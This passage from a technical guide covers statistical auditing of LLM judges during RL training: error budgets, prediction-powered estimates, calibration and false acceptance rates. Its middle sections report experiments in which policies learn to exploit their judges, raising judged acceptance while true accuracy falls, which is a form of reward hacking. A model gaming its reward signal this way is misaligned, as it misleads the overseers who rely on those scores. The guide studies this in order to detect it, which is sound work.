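No test is best for both a sudden drop and a slow decline. Comparing against the average of the earlier rounds is best for a sudden drop because the average gives a more precise baseline, but a slow decline lowers that average. A comparison with round 1 plus a trend test is a sensible default, since each works reasonably well where the other is weaker.

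### An error budget for the whole run

Repeated testing raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 23% for five independent comparisons at the 5% level. A team should therefore choose a total false-alarm rate before the first audit and divide it among the planned tests. If the total is 5%, each of five comparisons is tested at the 1% level. Detecting a ten-point fall then takes about 430 labels per round instead of 290.

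The shares don't have to be equal. If the main decision is whether to release the final policy, the team could give 0.5% to each of the first four tests and 3% to the last. If the run has no fixed end, the team can give 2.5% to the first test and halve the share for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. Later tests then become very strict, so a betting process like Li's is usually better for frequent checks.

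Splitting the budget this way is somewhat wasteful when tests share data, as they do when each compares a later round with the same first round. For correlated tests, Arawjo's simulations favor the *Romano–Wolf procedure*, which accounts for the correlation. But it needs all the test results at once, so a team can use it to review a finished run but not to decide in round 3 whether to pause.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose false-alarm guarantee holds over any number of rounds. The method splits the allowed false-alarm probability between an upper limit for the baseline error rate and a lower limit for the average error rate in all later rounds. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the team chooses. To monitor a judge,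 a team can count each disagreement with a human as an error.

The guarantee requires a wider margin. With 450 baseline labels and a 2.5% share of the budget, the simplest limit they describe is 6.4 points above the measured error rate, compared with 3.7 for the usual approximation. Their own method uses a tighter limit. Averaging over rounds also makes a late fall in agreement look smaller. If disagreement stays at 20% for five rounds and jumps to 30% in the sixth, the average rises by only 1.7 points. The method is therefore better at confirming lasting damage than at catching a new fault quickly.

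### Using the judge to estimate true quality

The audit labels can also show how good the policy really is. The judge's average over all outputs has little sampling error but may be biased, while the human average over the audit is unbiased but noisy. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them:

estimated quality = judge's mean on all outputs + mean of (human − judge) on the audited outputs

For example, suppose a judge accepts 82% of 10,000 outputs. In a random audit of 200 of them, the judge accepts 81% and people accept 74%, so the average difference between human and judge is −0.07. The estimated human acceptance rate for all 10,000 is then 0.82 − 0.07 = 0.75. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.40 across outputs, the standard error is about 0.40/√200 = 0.028, since the judge's average over 10,000 outputs adds almost no error. The human labels alone would give a standard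 error of 0.031. With the judge's scores, 200 human labels are about as useful as 230 without them.

For pass/fail labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance when the audited outputs are separate from the N outputs that only the judge scores. In simplified notation, it is

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (disagreement rate − gap²)/n

where p is the judge's acceptance rate and the gap is the difference between the judge's and the humans' acceptance rates. The example's standard deviation of 0.40 corresponds to 83.5% agreement. If the true share of good outputs is θ, human labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. The combined estimate is therefore more precise only when the disagreement rate minus the squared gap is below roughly θ(1 − θ). With 75% good outputs and no gap, the judge needs about 81% agreement to be of any help, and with 90% good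 outputs it needs about 91%. A judge that helped in round 1 can make the estimate noisier in round 6 simply because the policy has improved.

A weight λ on the judge's scores solves this:

estimated quality = H̄ₙ + λ(J̄_N − J̄ₙ)

H̄ₙ and J̄ₙ are the human and judge averages on the audit, and J̄_N is the judge's average on all outputs. The formula adjusts the human average for chance differences between the audited outputs and the whole set. In the example, the judge scores the audited outputs slightly lower on average than the whole set, so the human average of 0.74 is probably a little low. Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 uses only the human average. The best value here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.746 with a standard error of 0.026, about as precise as 275 human labels without the judge.

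The best λ depends on the correlation between the judge's and the humans' scores, which the team must estimate from the audit. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for this kind of correction and considers it worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4. At 0.4, the correction makes the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels without it. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use. The squared correlation in the example is about 0.28, so the benefit is modest.

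The correction requires a random audit, and the team must recompute the correction every round. If the policy learns to exploit the judge in round 4, the difference measured in round 3 is out of date.

Testing the judge's scores without correction is much riskier. With 10,000 outputs per round, a rise of 1.1 points in the judge's acceptance rate is statistically significant, even if it consists entirely of judge error. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, uncorrected tests produced false positives most often when measures such as quadratic-weighted kappa were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range of agreement that researchers call almost perfect. One likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can be statistically significant. Corrected versions of nine common tests kept false positives near the intended rate across 2,046 simulated scenarios per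 test, as long as the labeled items were a random sample.

#### The factor-of-two limit

It is natural to hope that a better formula would let a team replace most human labels with judge scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this hope has a limit. They consider pass/fail labels, a random sample with both human and judge labels, and any number of further outputs with judge labels only. No unbiased estimate that treats the judge as a black box can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

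1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between human and judge labels. They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ true score of the evaluated model

Under that condition, using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels, however many outputs it scores. In a training loop, the true score is the share of the policy's outputs that people would accept.

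The running example doesn't meet the condition, because its agreement of 83.5% is higher than its true score of 75%. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to such cases. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε no greater than 1, the limit is 2/ε. Here ε is 0.165/0.25 = 0.66, so the limit is about 3. But the actual correlation permits a factor of only 1.4, so failing to meet the condition doesn't guarantee a large saving. If the policy improves to 90% good outputs while agreement stays at 83.5%, the condition holds and the factor-of-two limit applies.

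High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores are informative. A judge that matches people on 82% of outputs purely by chance, as in the earlier kappa example, can have zero average bias, but its scores carry no information about which outputs are good. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the best possible factor for pass/fail judgments exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

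The theorem assumes that the human labels come from a uniform random sample. Its condition may fail when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the team has enough data to train a specialized judge. For example, the theorem might not apply to a judge that checks whether a summary names every party to a contract.

### Choosing outputs for human review

Another way to save labels is to send people the outputs on which their answer is hardest to predict. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with several cheap judges. The program first selects outputs uniformly at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then trains a model on the judges' scores to predict the human label and how uncertain that label is. Each new output goes to a person with probability π, which is proportional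 to the uncertainty, within the overall budget and with a minimum of 5% in most experiments.

With f for the predicted human label and Y for the actual one, each output contributes

f if nobody reviews it, or f + (Y − f)/π if somebody does

A bad output (Y = 0) with a prediction of 0.9 and a one in four chance of review contributes 0.9 if it isn't reviewed and 0.9 − 0.9/0.25 = −2.7 if it is. Its average contribution is 0, the correct label, even though the prediction was badly wrong. The full method also learns how much weight to give the predictions. To build its interval, it bets against every candidate value of the average, much as Li's method bets against the hypothesis that the judge hasn't changed, and keeps the values that the bets don't rule out. The interval is valid no matter when the team stops labeling.

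Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 outputs and three judges at several audit rates. The widths below are for ordinary 95% intervals that the program calculates once, at the end:

| Share audited | Human labels alone (calculated) | Predictions with uniform auditing | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| 15% | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

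The adaptive intervals contained the true value in 94.6% to 95.6% of runs. Most of the improvement over human labels alone comes from using predictions, and the adaptive method adds less. Choosing outputs by how much the judges disagreed was much worse than choosing uniformly, because judges can disagree about an output whose human label is easy to predict.

Three further tests of the method used poor judges and a 20% audit rate. In the first, every judge was too generous, raising a score of 0.50 to 0.82. In the second, the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In the third, all the judges misread the same 8% of outputs. In all three, the intervals that allow stopping at any time remained valid, and the method needed fewer labels than competing methods. The intervals are valid because outputs are selected for review at random, so poor judges can widen them but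 can't make them invalid.

One experiment measured a judge's agreement with people, the same quantity a training team tracks. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' replies, agreement was about 62%. The adaptive method needed about 870 labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the strongest competitor needed about 1,100. But a team that fixes its sample size in advance can get the same width from a simple random sample of 360. Being able to stop at any time more than doubles the number of labels required, and a team with scheduled audits seldom needs that option.

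The method also assumes that the outputs come from an unchanging source and that human labels contain no errors. A team can meet the first assumption by sampling from one saved checkpoint and restarting the method each round. Restarting means relearning where the uncertainty is, so the method makes most sense for audits of many hundreds of labels.

### A budget for six rounds

For a loop that starts near 80% agreement, a team could divide 2,400 human judgments like this:

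| | Round 1 | Each of rounds 2–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels on new outputs | 450 | 250 | 1,700 |
| Second labels, for the human ceiling | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| Old outputs relabeled, for rater drift | 0 | 70 | 350 |
| All judgments | 550 | 370 | 2,400 |

At three minutes per judgment, the labeling takes 120 hours. The team labels one output per prompt and plans six one-sided tests for a fall in agreement. Five tests compare a later round with round 1, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The sixth checks the trend after round 6, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The total false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%.

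With these numbers, a comparison raises an alarm when agreement is about 8.6 points below its round 1 level. It has a 65% chance of detecting a true fall of 10 points, 82% for 12 points, and 96% for 15. If the fall lasts, later rounds provide more chances to detect it. The trend test has an 89% chance of detecting a steady loss of two points per round. This budget is too small to detect five-point falls reliably, since even one uncorrected comparison per round would require more than 6,500 labels over the run.

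Second labels on 50 outputs measure the human ceiling to within about 11 points, which is enough to detect that a round's outputs are much harder for people to label, but not enough to detect a slight change. The 250 first labels can also be used to estimate true quality at no extra cost. Combining them with the judge from the earlier example gives a margin of about 4.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the human labels alone.

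The team should reserve another 250 human judgments for the first alarm and use them on a new random sample from the same checkpoint. The result that set off the alarm probably exaggerates the fall, because a sample in which agreement is low by chance is more likely to trigger it. The new sample gives a fair estimate of the fall.

If the team can afford only half as many first labels, it should hold fewer audits rather than shrink all six. With 225 labels in round 1 and 125 in each later round, the chance of detecting a 10-point fall in any one comparison drops to 32%. The team could instead divide the same 850 labels among three audits, with 350 in round 1 and 250 each in rounds 4 and 6. That leaves two comparisons, and with a 1.5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of detection is 73%. However, a fall that begins in round 2 would go unnoticed until at least round 4.

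## Checking calibration and wrongly accepted answers on new outputs

A team can also use the labels from a fresh audit to find out which of a judge's scores it can still trust. Many judges give a score or a probability instead of only a verdict, and the team can compare these with the human labels. *Calibration* is the match between the judge's stated probability and the observed rate of good outputs. A judge is well calibrated if people accept about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 and the match is as close at other scores.

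### Comparing scores with human labels

To check this, the team sorts the audited outputs into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. For each bin i, it computes the judge's average score S̄ᵢ and the share of outputs that people accept, H̄ᵢ. Two figures summarize the bins:

expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |S̄ᵢ − H̄ᵢ|

signed error = Σ (nᵢ/n) × (S̄ᵢ − H̄ᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of outputs in bin i, and n is the total. ECE measures the typical size of the mismatch. The signed error is the mean signed gap introduced earlier, so it is positive when the judge is too generous.

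A score from 0 to 9 isn't a probability, so the team has to convert it first, for instance by replacing each score with the human acceptance rate at that score in the first audit. Stated probabilities usually need a conversion too. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that GPT-4 Turbo picked the same reply as most human annotators on 72% of pairs, but its probabilities had an ECE of 0.217, mainly from overconfidence. A common remedy is a *Platt fit*, which adjusts a probability p with two numbers, a and b, estimated from labeled outputs:

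adjusted log-odds = a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b

The team should then freeze the conversion and the bin edges, because refitting the conversion every round would make the judge look calibrated every time.

The table shows a hypothetical judge that starts out perfectly calibrated. The average score in each bin is its midpoint.

| Judge's score | Round 1: share of outputs | Humans accept | Round 3: share of outputs | Humans accept | Round 6: share of outputs | Humans accept |
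|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 25% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 20% | 64% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 15% | 90% | 35% | 74% | 60% | 60% |

The judge's mean score rises from 0.53 to 0.66 and then 0.75, while human acceptance rises from 53% to 60% and then falls to 56%. ECE rises from 0 to 0.056 and then 0.192. The signed error is the same because the judge's score is too high in every mismatch. If the team plots human acceptance against the judge's score, with one line per round, the three lines coincide at low scores and separate at high scores.

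With 250 labels per round, the top bin gives the clearest warning. In round 3, the overall signed error is about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline, but the top bin's 16-point shortfall, measured on about 88 labels, is more than three standard errors from zero. The team should choose the top bin as its main test in advance, because checking all five bins and reporting the worst would produce false alarms.

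ECE is less useful with so few labels because random variation in each bin counts as error. Even the perfectly calibrated judge of round 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.05. ECE also doesn't show whether the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* points out that a judge giving every output the average acceptance rate has an ECE of 0, yet the policy would learn nothing from its scores. The paper therefore also reports the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true label (1 or 0), which penalizes both poor calibration and failure to tell good outputs from bad ones.

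### Why the highest scores fail first

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether or not they deserve their scores. In the example, the top bin grows from 15% of outputs in round 1 to 35% in round 3. If 90% of the outputs in the original 15 percentage points are still good, then only 62% of those in the added 20 points can be good. Many of the added outputs reached the top bin because they had acquired a feature that the judge overrates. Low-scoring outputs are less likely to mislead the team this way, because training makes them rarer.

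The team also has the least evidence about these new outputs. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a system where a model predicts the benefit of each proposal from records of earlier results. Reinforcement learning increasingly favors highly rated proposals that the original records may not cover. The remedy is to pause between stretches of training, carry out some of the current top-rated proposals, and add the real results to the records. In a loop with a model judge, the equivalent is to have people label a sample from the top bin. As Ackermann and colleagues showed, more labels on the first policy's outputs would not help.

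Miscalibration changes how strongly the policy learns from each output. *SWE-RM* (2025), which studies reward models for programming agents, defines the bias at each score as the difference between the score and the actual success rate. That bias multiplies the policy update. GRPO cancels any constant bias, so the harm comes from bias that varies with the score. By round 6 in the example, people accept 60% of outputs in the top bin and 64% in the bin below. Training still pushes the policy toward the top bin, and no conversion that keeps the scores in the same order can correct this.

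### False acceptances at a fixed threshold

The top bin can also become less reliable even if the policy hasn't learned to fool the judge. Suppose 40% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones score above 0.8. If half of all outputs are good, 89% of those in the top bin are good. If the team switches to harder prompts and only 17% of outputs are good, that figure drops to 62%, even though the judge scores good and bad outputs as before.

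Tracking the false acceptance rate helps separate these cases, because it covers only bad outputs. The team chooses an acceptance threshold on the starting policy's outputs, then applies it unchanged to new ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. A team with human labels would use the score that 80% of human-accepted outputs meet or exceed. The threshold is only for measurement, so training can still use the full range of scores.

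Judges start with different false acceptance rates, so Wang compares them with the *fooled fraction*:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the current false acceptance rate, and FPR₀ is the rate before training. The fraction is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. It is negative if the judge has become better at rejecting wrong answers.

The rate could still rise simply because the policy corrects its obvious mistakes first, leaving ones that are harder to spot. Wang checked for this by recomputing the rate on 324 problems that both of his starting policies had always gotten wrong. The results were close to those for all problems, so a change in which problems the policy got wrong does not explain the rise.

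### Wang's experiments on grade-school mathematics

Wang trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judges were eight other language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which stayed frozen during training. They saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the answer key. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Wang converted this score to a probability using a mapping fitted to the starting policies' own answers, so the later results occurred despite calibration before training.

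Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the acceptance rate for the small policy's answers on 200 held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer at the end, it must also have accepted at least 88% of the wrong ones (0.66 out of 0.75).

The fooled fraction comes from the answers sampled during training, not from the held-out problems. For this pairing, the false acceptance rate was 0.265 before training and 0.86 in steps 101 to 150:

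h = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81

Wang reports 0.816, presumably from unrounded rates. The table gives the results for the small policy under seven judges. *Onset* is the average step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3 and stayed there for two consecutive five-step windows.

| Judge | Held-out acceptance | Final held-out accuracy (0.33 at the start) | False acceptance rate | Fooled fraction | Onset (step) |
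|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 19 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 14 |
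| OLMo 2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 13 |

These onsets are early. Each step used 64 answers, so the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 0.3 after about 1,100 answers. It reached 0.5 after 21 to 34 steps, depending on the run. By a first audit at step 200, the judge would have been failing for most of the run. The speed will vary with training settings, but it makes sense to hold the first audit early and space out later ones if nothing has changed.

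The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the answer 0.82. Wang sampled 220 accepted answers. The first error was a wrong approach in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. In nearly all pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. An audit that only checks for gibberish or padding would miss such errors, and a labeler who skims might miss them too.

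#### What determined how badly a judge was fooled

Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge. Before training, he measured each judge's *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC tended to end with a lower fooled fraction. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, which is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Within each model family, the larger judge had a lower fooled fraction. But size did not predict the fooled fraction well across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fractions from 0.37 to 0.85.

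Another theory is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy learns to fool the judge. The small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a larger gap than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, so on this theory it should take at least as long to fool its judge. But it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy. This counts against the gap as the main factor, though 12 pairings are too few to statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own AUC.

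#### What the control run changes

Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, to check whether accuracy had stayed flat under bad judges only because the training recipe doesn't work. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges are probably why its accuracy had not improved before. The small policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it might not have improved under a perfect judge either. But it finished at 0.32 with the answer key, so the recipe is unlikely to explain its falls to 0.09 and 0.02 under the weakest judges.

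Human acceptance rates can also rise when the policy has learned little. In the experiments, by step 50 under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the small policy's randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 points. When the policy always chose its most probable next word, accuracy had changed by only 0.4 points. Training had mostly made the samples less varied, so they more often matched the answer the policy was already most likely to give. A team that labels sampled outputs could mistake this effect for learning. It can check by labeling some outputs generated by always choosing the most probable next word.

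#### An inconclusive test of early warnings

It would be useful to know before training how badly a judge will be fooled. Wang compared eight candidate predictors with three baselines, including AUC, on the first eight pairings. He selected the steepness of the relation between the judge's raw score and correctness, recorded his predictions, and then trained the small policy with three new judges. The selected predictor ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ranked all three correctly. A random predictor has a one in six chance of putting three judges in the right order, so the test cannot show which predictor is better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) had more success with the related question of which flaw a policy exploits first. It was the flaw with the highest product of how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge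 accepted it.

The study is small, covering one task with two to four runs per pairing, and its judges answered without reasoning first. An AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain the main findings, because Wang and the agent checked 300 accepted answers that the key had marked wrong and found that only 17 were right.

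### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a different outcome. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was a 27-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. The researchers gave the judge each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and applied a Platt fit based on 1,024 answers from four other models. They then froze this whole scoring procedure.

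On the policy's own answers, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074. Its average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no upward trend. Training with the judge raised the policy's accuracy on held-out problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using the answer key and 72.8% using a random reward.

The study's own comparison suggests that something other than careful calibration protected the first judge, and that the same thing probably protected a less well-calibrated one. The researchers also trained a policy with a more ordinary judge based on the same 27-billion-parameter model. This judge's ECE was nearly twice as high, at 0.141, but it was too cautious rather than too generous, and its gap to the truth did not turn positive either. The policy it trained reached 75.5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from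 76.8%.

| | Wang | *Calibrated Decision Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.5B and 1.5B parameters | 1.7B parameters |
| Judge | 0.6B to 8B, used as released | 27B, trained to make decisions |
| Judge's AUC | 0.68 to 0.89 before training | 0.96 during training |
| Advantage | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Not divided |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | None | Small |
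| Answers per step | 64 | 256 |
| Runs per setting | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Main measure | False acceptance at a fixed threshold | ECE and signed error |

The judge's ability to recognize correct answers is the most plausible explanation, since it fits Wang's correlation. Relative size alone doesn't explain it, because Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was also about 15 times as large as the small policy, and its false acceptance rate still nearly tripled. How much the policies could improve at the task itself may also matter. Wang's small policy barely improved even when trained with the answer key, so exploiting the judge's errors was the easiest way to earn more reward.

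How the advantage is calculated could also contribute. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so score differences within those groups don't reflect correctness. If the program divides by the standard deviation, as Wang's did, it enlarges these small differences until they count as much as those between correct and incorrect answers. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the explanations are guesses.

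The signed error is also the less sensitive measure. If a quarter of the answers are wrong and the judge's average score for them rises by 8 points, the overall signed error moves by only 2 points. A steady signed error is therefore weaker evidence than a steady false acceptance rate. The researchers do report a false acceptance rate for a separate run, on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, and it stayed at 9% to 10%. But the judge became overconfident, as its average probability was 0.28 while the true accuracy was 0.17. As in the earlier example of harder prompts, the judge was no easier to fool than at the start, but its calibration had been fitted on mixed problems and did not suit a set in which 83% of the answers were wrong. New calibration labels would address this, whereas a rising false acceptance rate would require a better judge.

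The evidence that calibration lasts comes from one run per reward, only on mathematics, and both researchers work for the company that built the judge.

### Tasks without answer keys

Both studies could label every output automatically, which is impossible for most tasks that need a model judge. The closest substitute is to mix *probes* into the training prompts. Probes are prompts whose responses a program can check, such as word problems, programming tasks with tests, or requests with a rule such as a word limit. The judge scores these responses using its usual prompt, without the answer key. The team then computes the false acceptance rate on the probes at every step, without human labels.

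Probes are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the judge starts accepting wrong sums that end with a confident line, it will probably overrate that kind of line elsewhere too. But a judge that stays accurate on sums may still reward empty sympathy in replies to complaints. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows how much a single judge's reliability varies by subject, even when the policy isn't trained. Among answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before any adjustment, 94% were right on a general knowledge test, 87% in mathematics and 74% in programming. Refitting on 100 programming answers lowered the ECE for programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

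The program that checks the answers can also make mistakes, so someone should read a few dozen supposed false acceptances from each round. Several of Wang's policies stopped writing the final answer in the expected format during training. His original checker marked correct answers as wrong if they weren't in that format, so it would have counted the judge's correct acceptances of those answers as false ones.

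For everything else, the team needs human labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes fitting a conversion from judge scores to trusted labels on one policy's outputs, then testing on a small labeled sample from each new policy whether the predicted labels match the trusted ones on average. If they don't, the team either refits the conversion or stops making claims about that policy's absolute quality. In an experiment with chatbot prompts, the conversion passed this test for three other policies but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, which it overrated by 0.31. The trusted labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, not from people, and nobody had trained the policies against the judge.

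The same test is also worth running on the top bin alone, because errors can cancel out and leave an average difference of zero. If the judge's average score in that bin is 0.9 but people accept only 80% of the outputs, about 85 labels give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Once training has moved many outputs into the top bin, a random audit of 250 outputs often includes 85 from it. Before then, the team can oversample the bin and use sampling weights when calculating the overall figures.

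### Sending uncertain cases to people

Teams can also use the judge's scores to choose which outputs people label. In *confidence-based escalation*, they accept the judge's verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold, and send other cases to a stronger judge or a person. For a pass/fail judge with score p, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is lowest at a score of 0.5.

Jung and colleagues show how to choose the threshold so that the remaining verdicts meet a target. They start with about 500 human-labeled pairs and a very strict threshold. Among the pairs that pass it, they count the judge's disagreements with people and compute an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, with 90% confidence. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the upper limit exceeds the target. With a target of 10%, the calculation might look like this:

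| Confidence threshold | Pairs that pass | Disagreements | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 10.7% |

The team would choose a threshold of 0.90, at which the judge decides 40% of the pairs. At 0.85 the measured rate is only 8.1%, but that estimate is too uncertain to guarantee that the true rate is at most 10%. In a test on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement, a chain of three judges met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials while deciding 63% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it had to decide all of them.

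In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when it is uncertain about a case and flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain afterward. The thresholds come from held-out examples with human labels and limit the probability of a wrong verdict among the cases the judge evaluates.

People may find the escalated cases difficult too. In Jung and colleagues' test, human annotators agreed less on the pairs that the judges declined to decide (0.82) than on the others (0.90), so a single human label may not settle them. If people take too long to answer during training, the team can leave the uncertain outputs out of the update, but the policy will learn nothing from them.

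#### Why the threshold needs new labels each round

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, and each policy update changes that distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by choosing the threshold on some models' replies and applying it to replies from other models. The threshold still met the target in more than 90% of trials. But those models had not been trained against the judge, so the test is weak evidence about a policy that has learned to exploit the judge.

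Other shifts do break the guarantee. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested thresholds meant to keep errors below 10% on tasks that differed from the calibration data. Their best method exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, and thresholds based on the model's highest probability did so in 5 to 15. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data doesn't cover, and they certify a new threshold for each kind of data once they have labels for it. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) similarly recommends watching for drift over a rolling window and repeating the threshold search, which it says takes little compute because it involves no training. In a loop with human labels, however, the new labels are expensive.

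If 150 of the fresh audit's 250 outputs pass the current threshold, and the judge and the labelers disagree on at most 9 of those 150, the team can certify with 90% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 10%. If they disagree on 10 or more, the team needs to choose a stricter threshold using the full procedure.

These labels on confident verdicts also catch errors that escalation misses. In round 6 of the earlier example, having people review the middle bin would cover 10% of outputs and 11% of the bad ones. More than half of the bad outputs are in the top bin, where the judge is confident and people would not otherwise check.

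## Why agreement can fall in a healthy loop and hold in a failing one

Agreement can fall even when the judge hasn't become worse, because training can make the policy's outputs more alike and so harder for both people and the judge to rank. It can also hold steady in a failing loop if people and the judge make the same mistakes, or if the most harmful mistakes are too rare to affect the overall agreement rate.

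### A health coach and its judge

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human audit covering several rounds of one training run. The run trained one model to coach people toward healthier habits and another to play the client. The coach used *motivational interviewing*, a style of conversation that draws out the client's own reasons for change. In each of 13 rounds, the coach wrote alternative replies at the same point in a conversation, and a frozen judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored them from 1 to 5 on three skills, one of which was empathy. Training favored one reply over another if it scored at least as high on every skill and higher on at least one. The client model learned from the same scores in reverse, so it became harder to coach.

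The judge's average score for the coach, tested against one fixed client, rose from 2.80 in round 1 to 4.25 in round 12. To check the preferences behind this rise, a trained practitioner picked the better reply in each of 20 pairs from each of four rounds, without knowing the round or the judge's choice. The table shows how many of the practitioner's choices matched the judge's. The "gap" is the difference between the judge's total scores for the two replies.

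| Round | All 20 pairs | The 10 pairs with the widest gap | The other 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 (90%) | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 16 (80%) | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 (65%) | 7 | 6 |
| 12 | 15 (75%) | 7 | 8 |

Long and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the coach improved, not because the judge got worse. In early rounds, one reply in a pair often contained a clear mistake, such as advice the client hadn't asked for. Later, both replies were competent and differed only in timing or phrasing, so the judge and the practitioner could reasonably prefer different ones.

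This is plausible, but the audit is too small to establish even that agreement fell. The 95% Wilson intervals for round 3 (70% to 97%) and round 9 (43% to 82%) overlap. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. That figure does not adjust for comparing the highest and lowest of four results. A trend test over all four rounds gives a p-value of about 0.15. The team would have needed about 40 pairs per round for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 65%.

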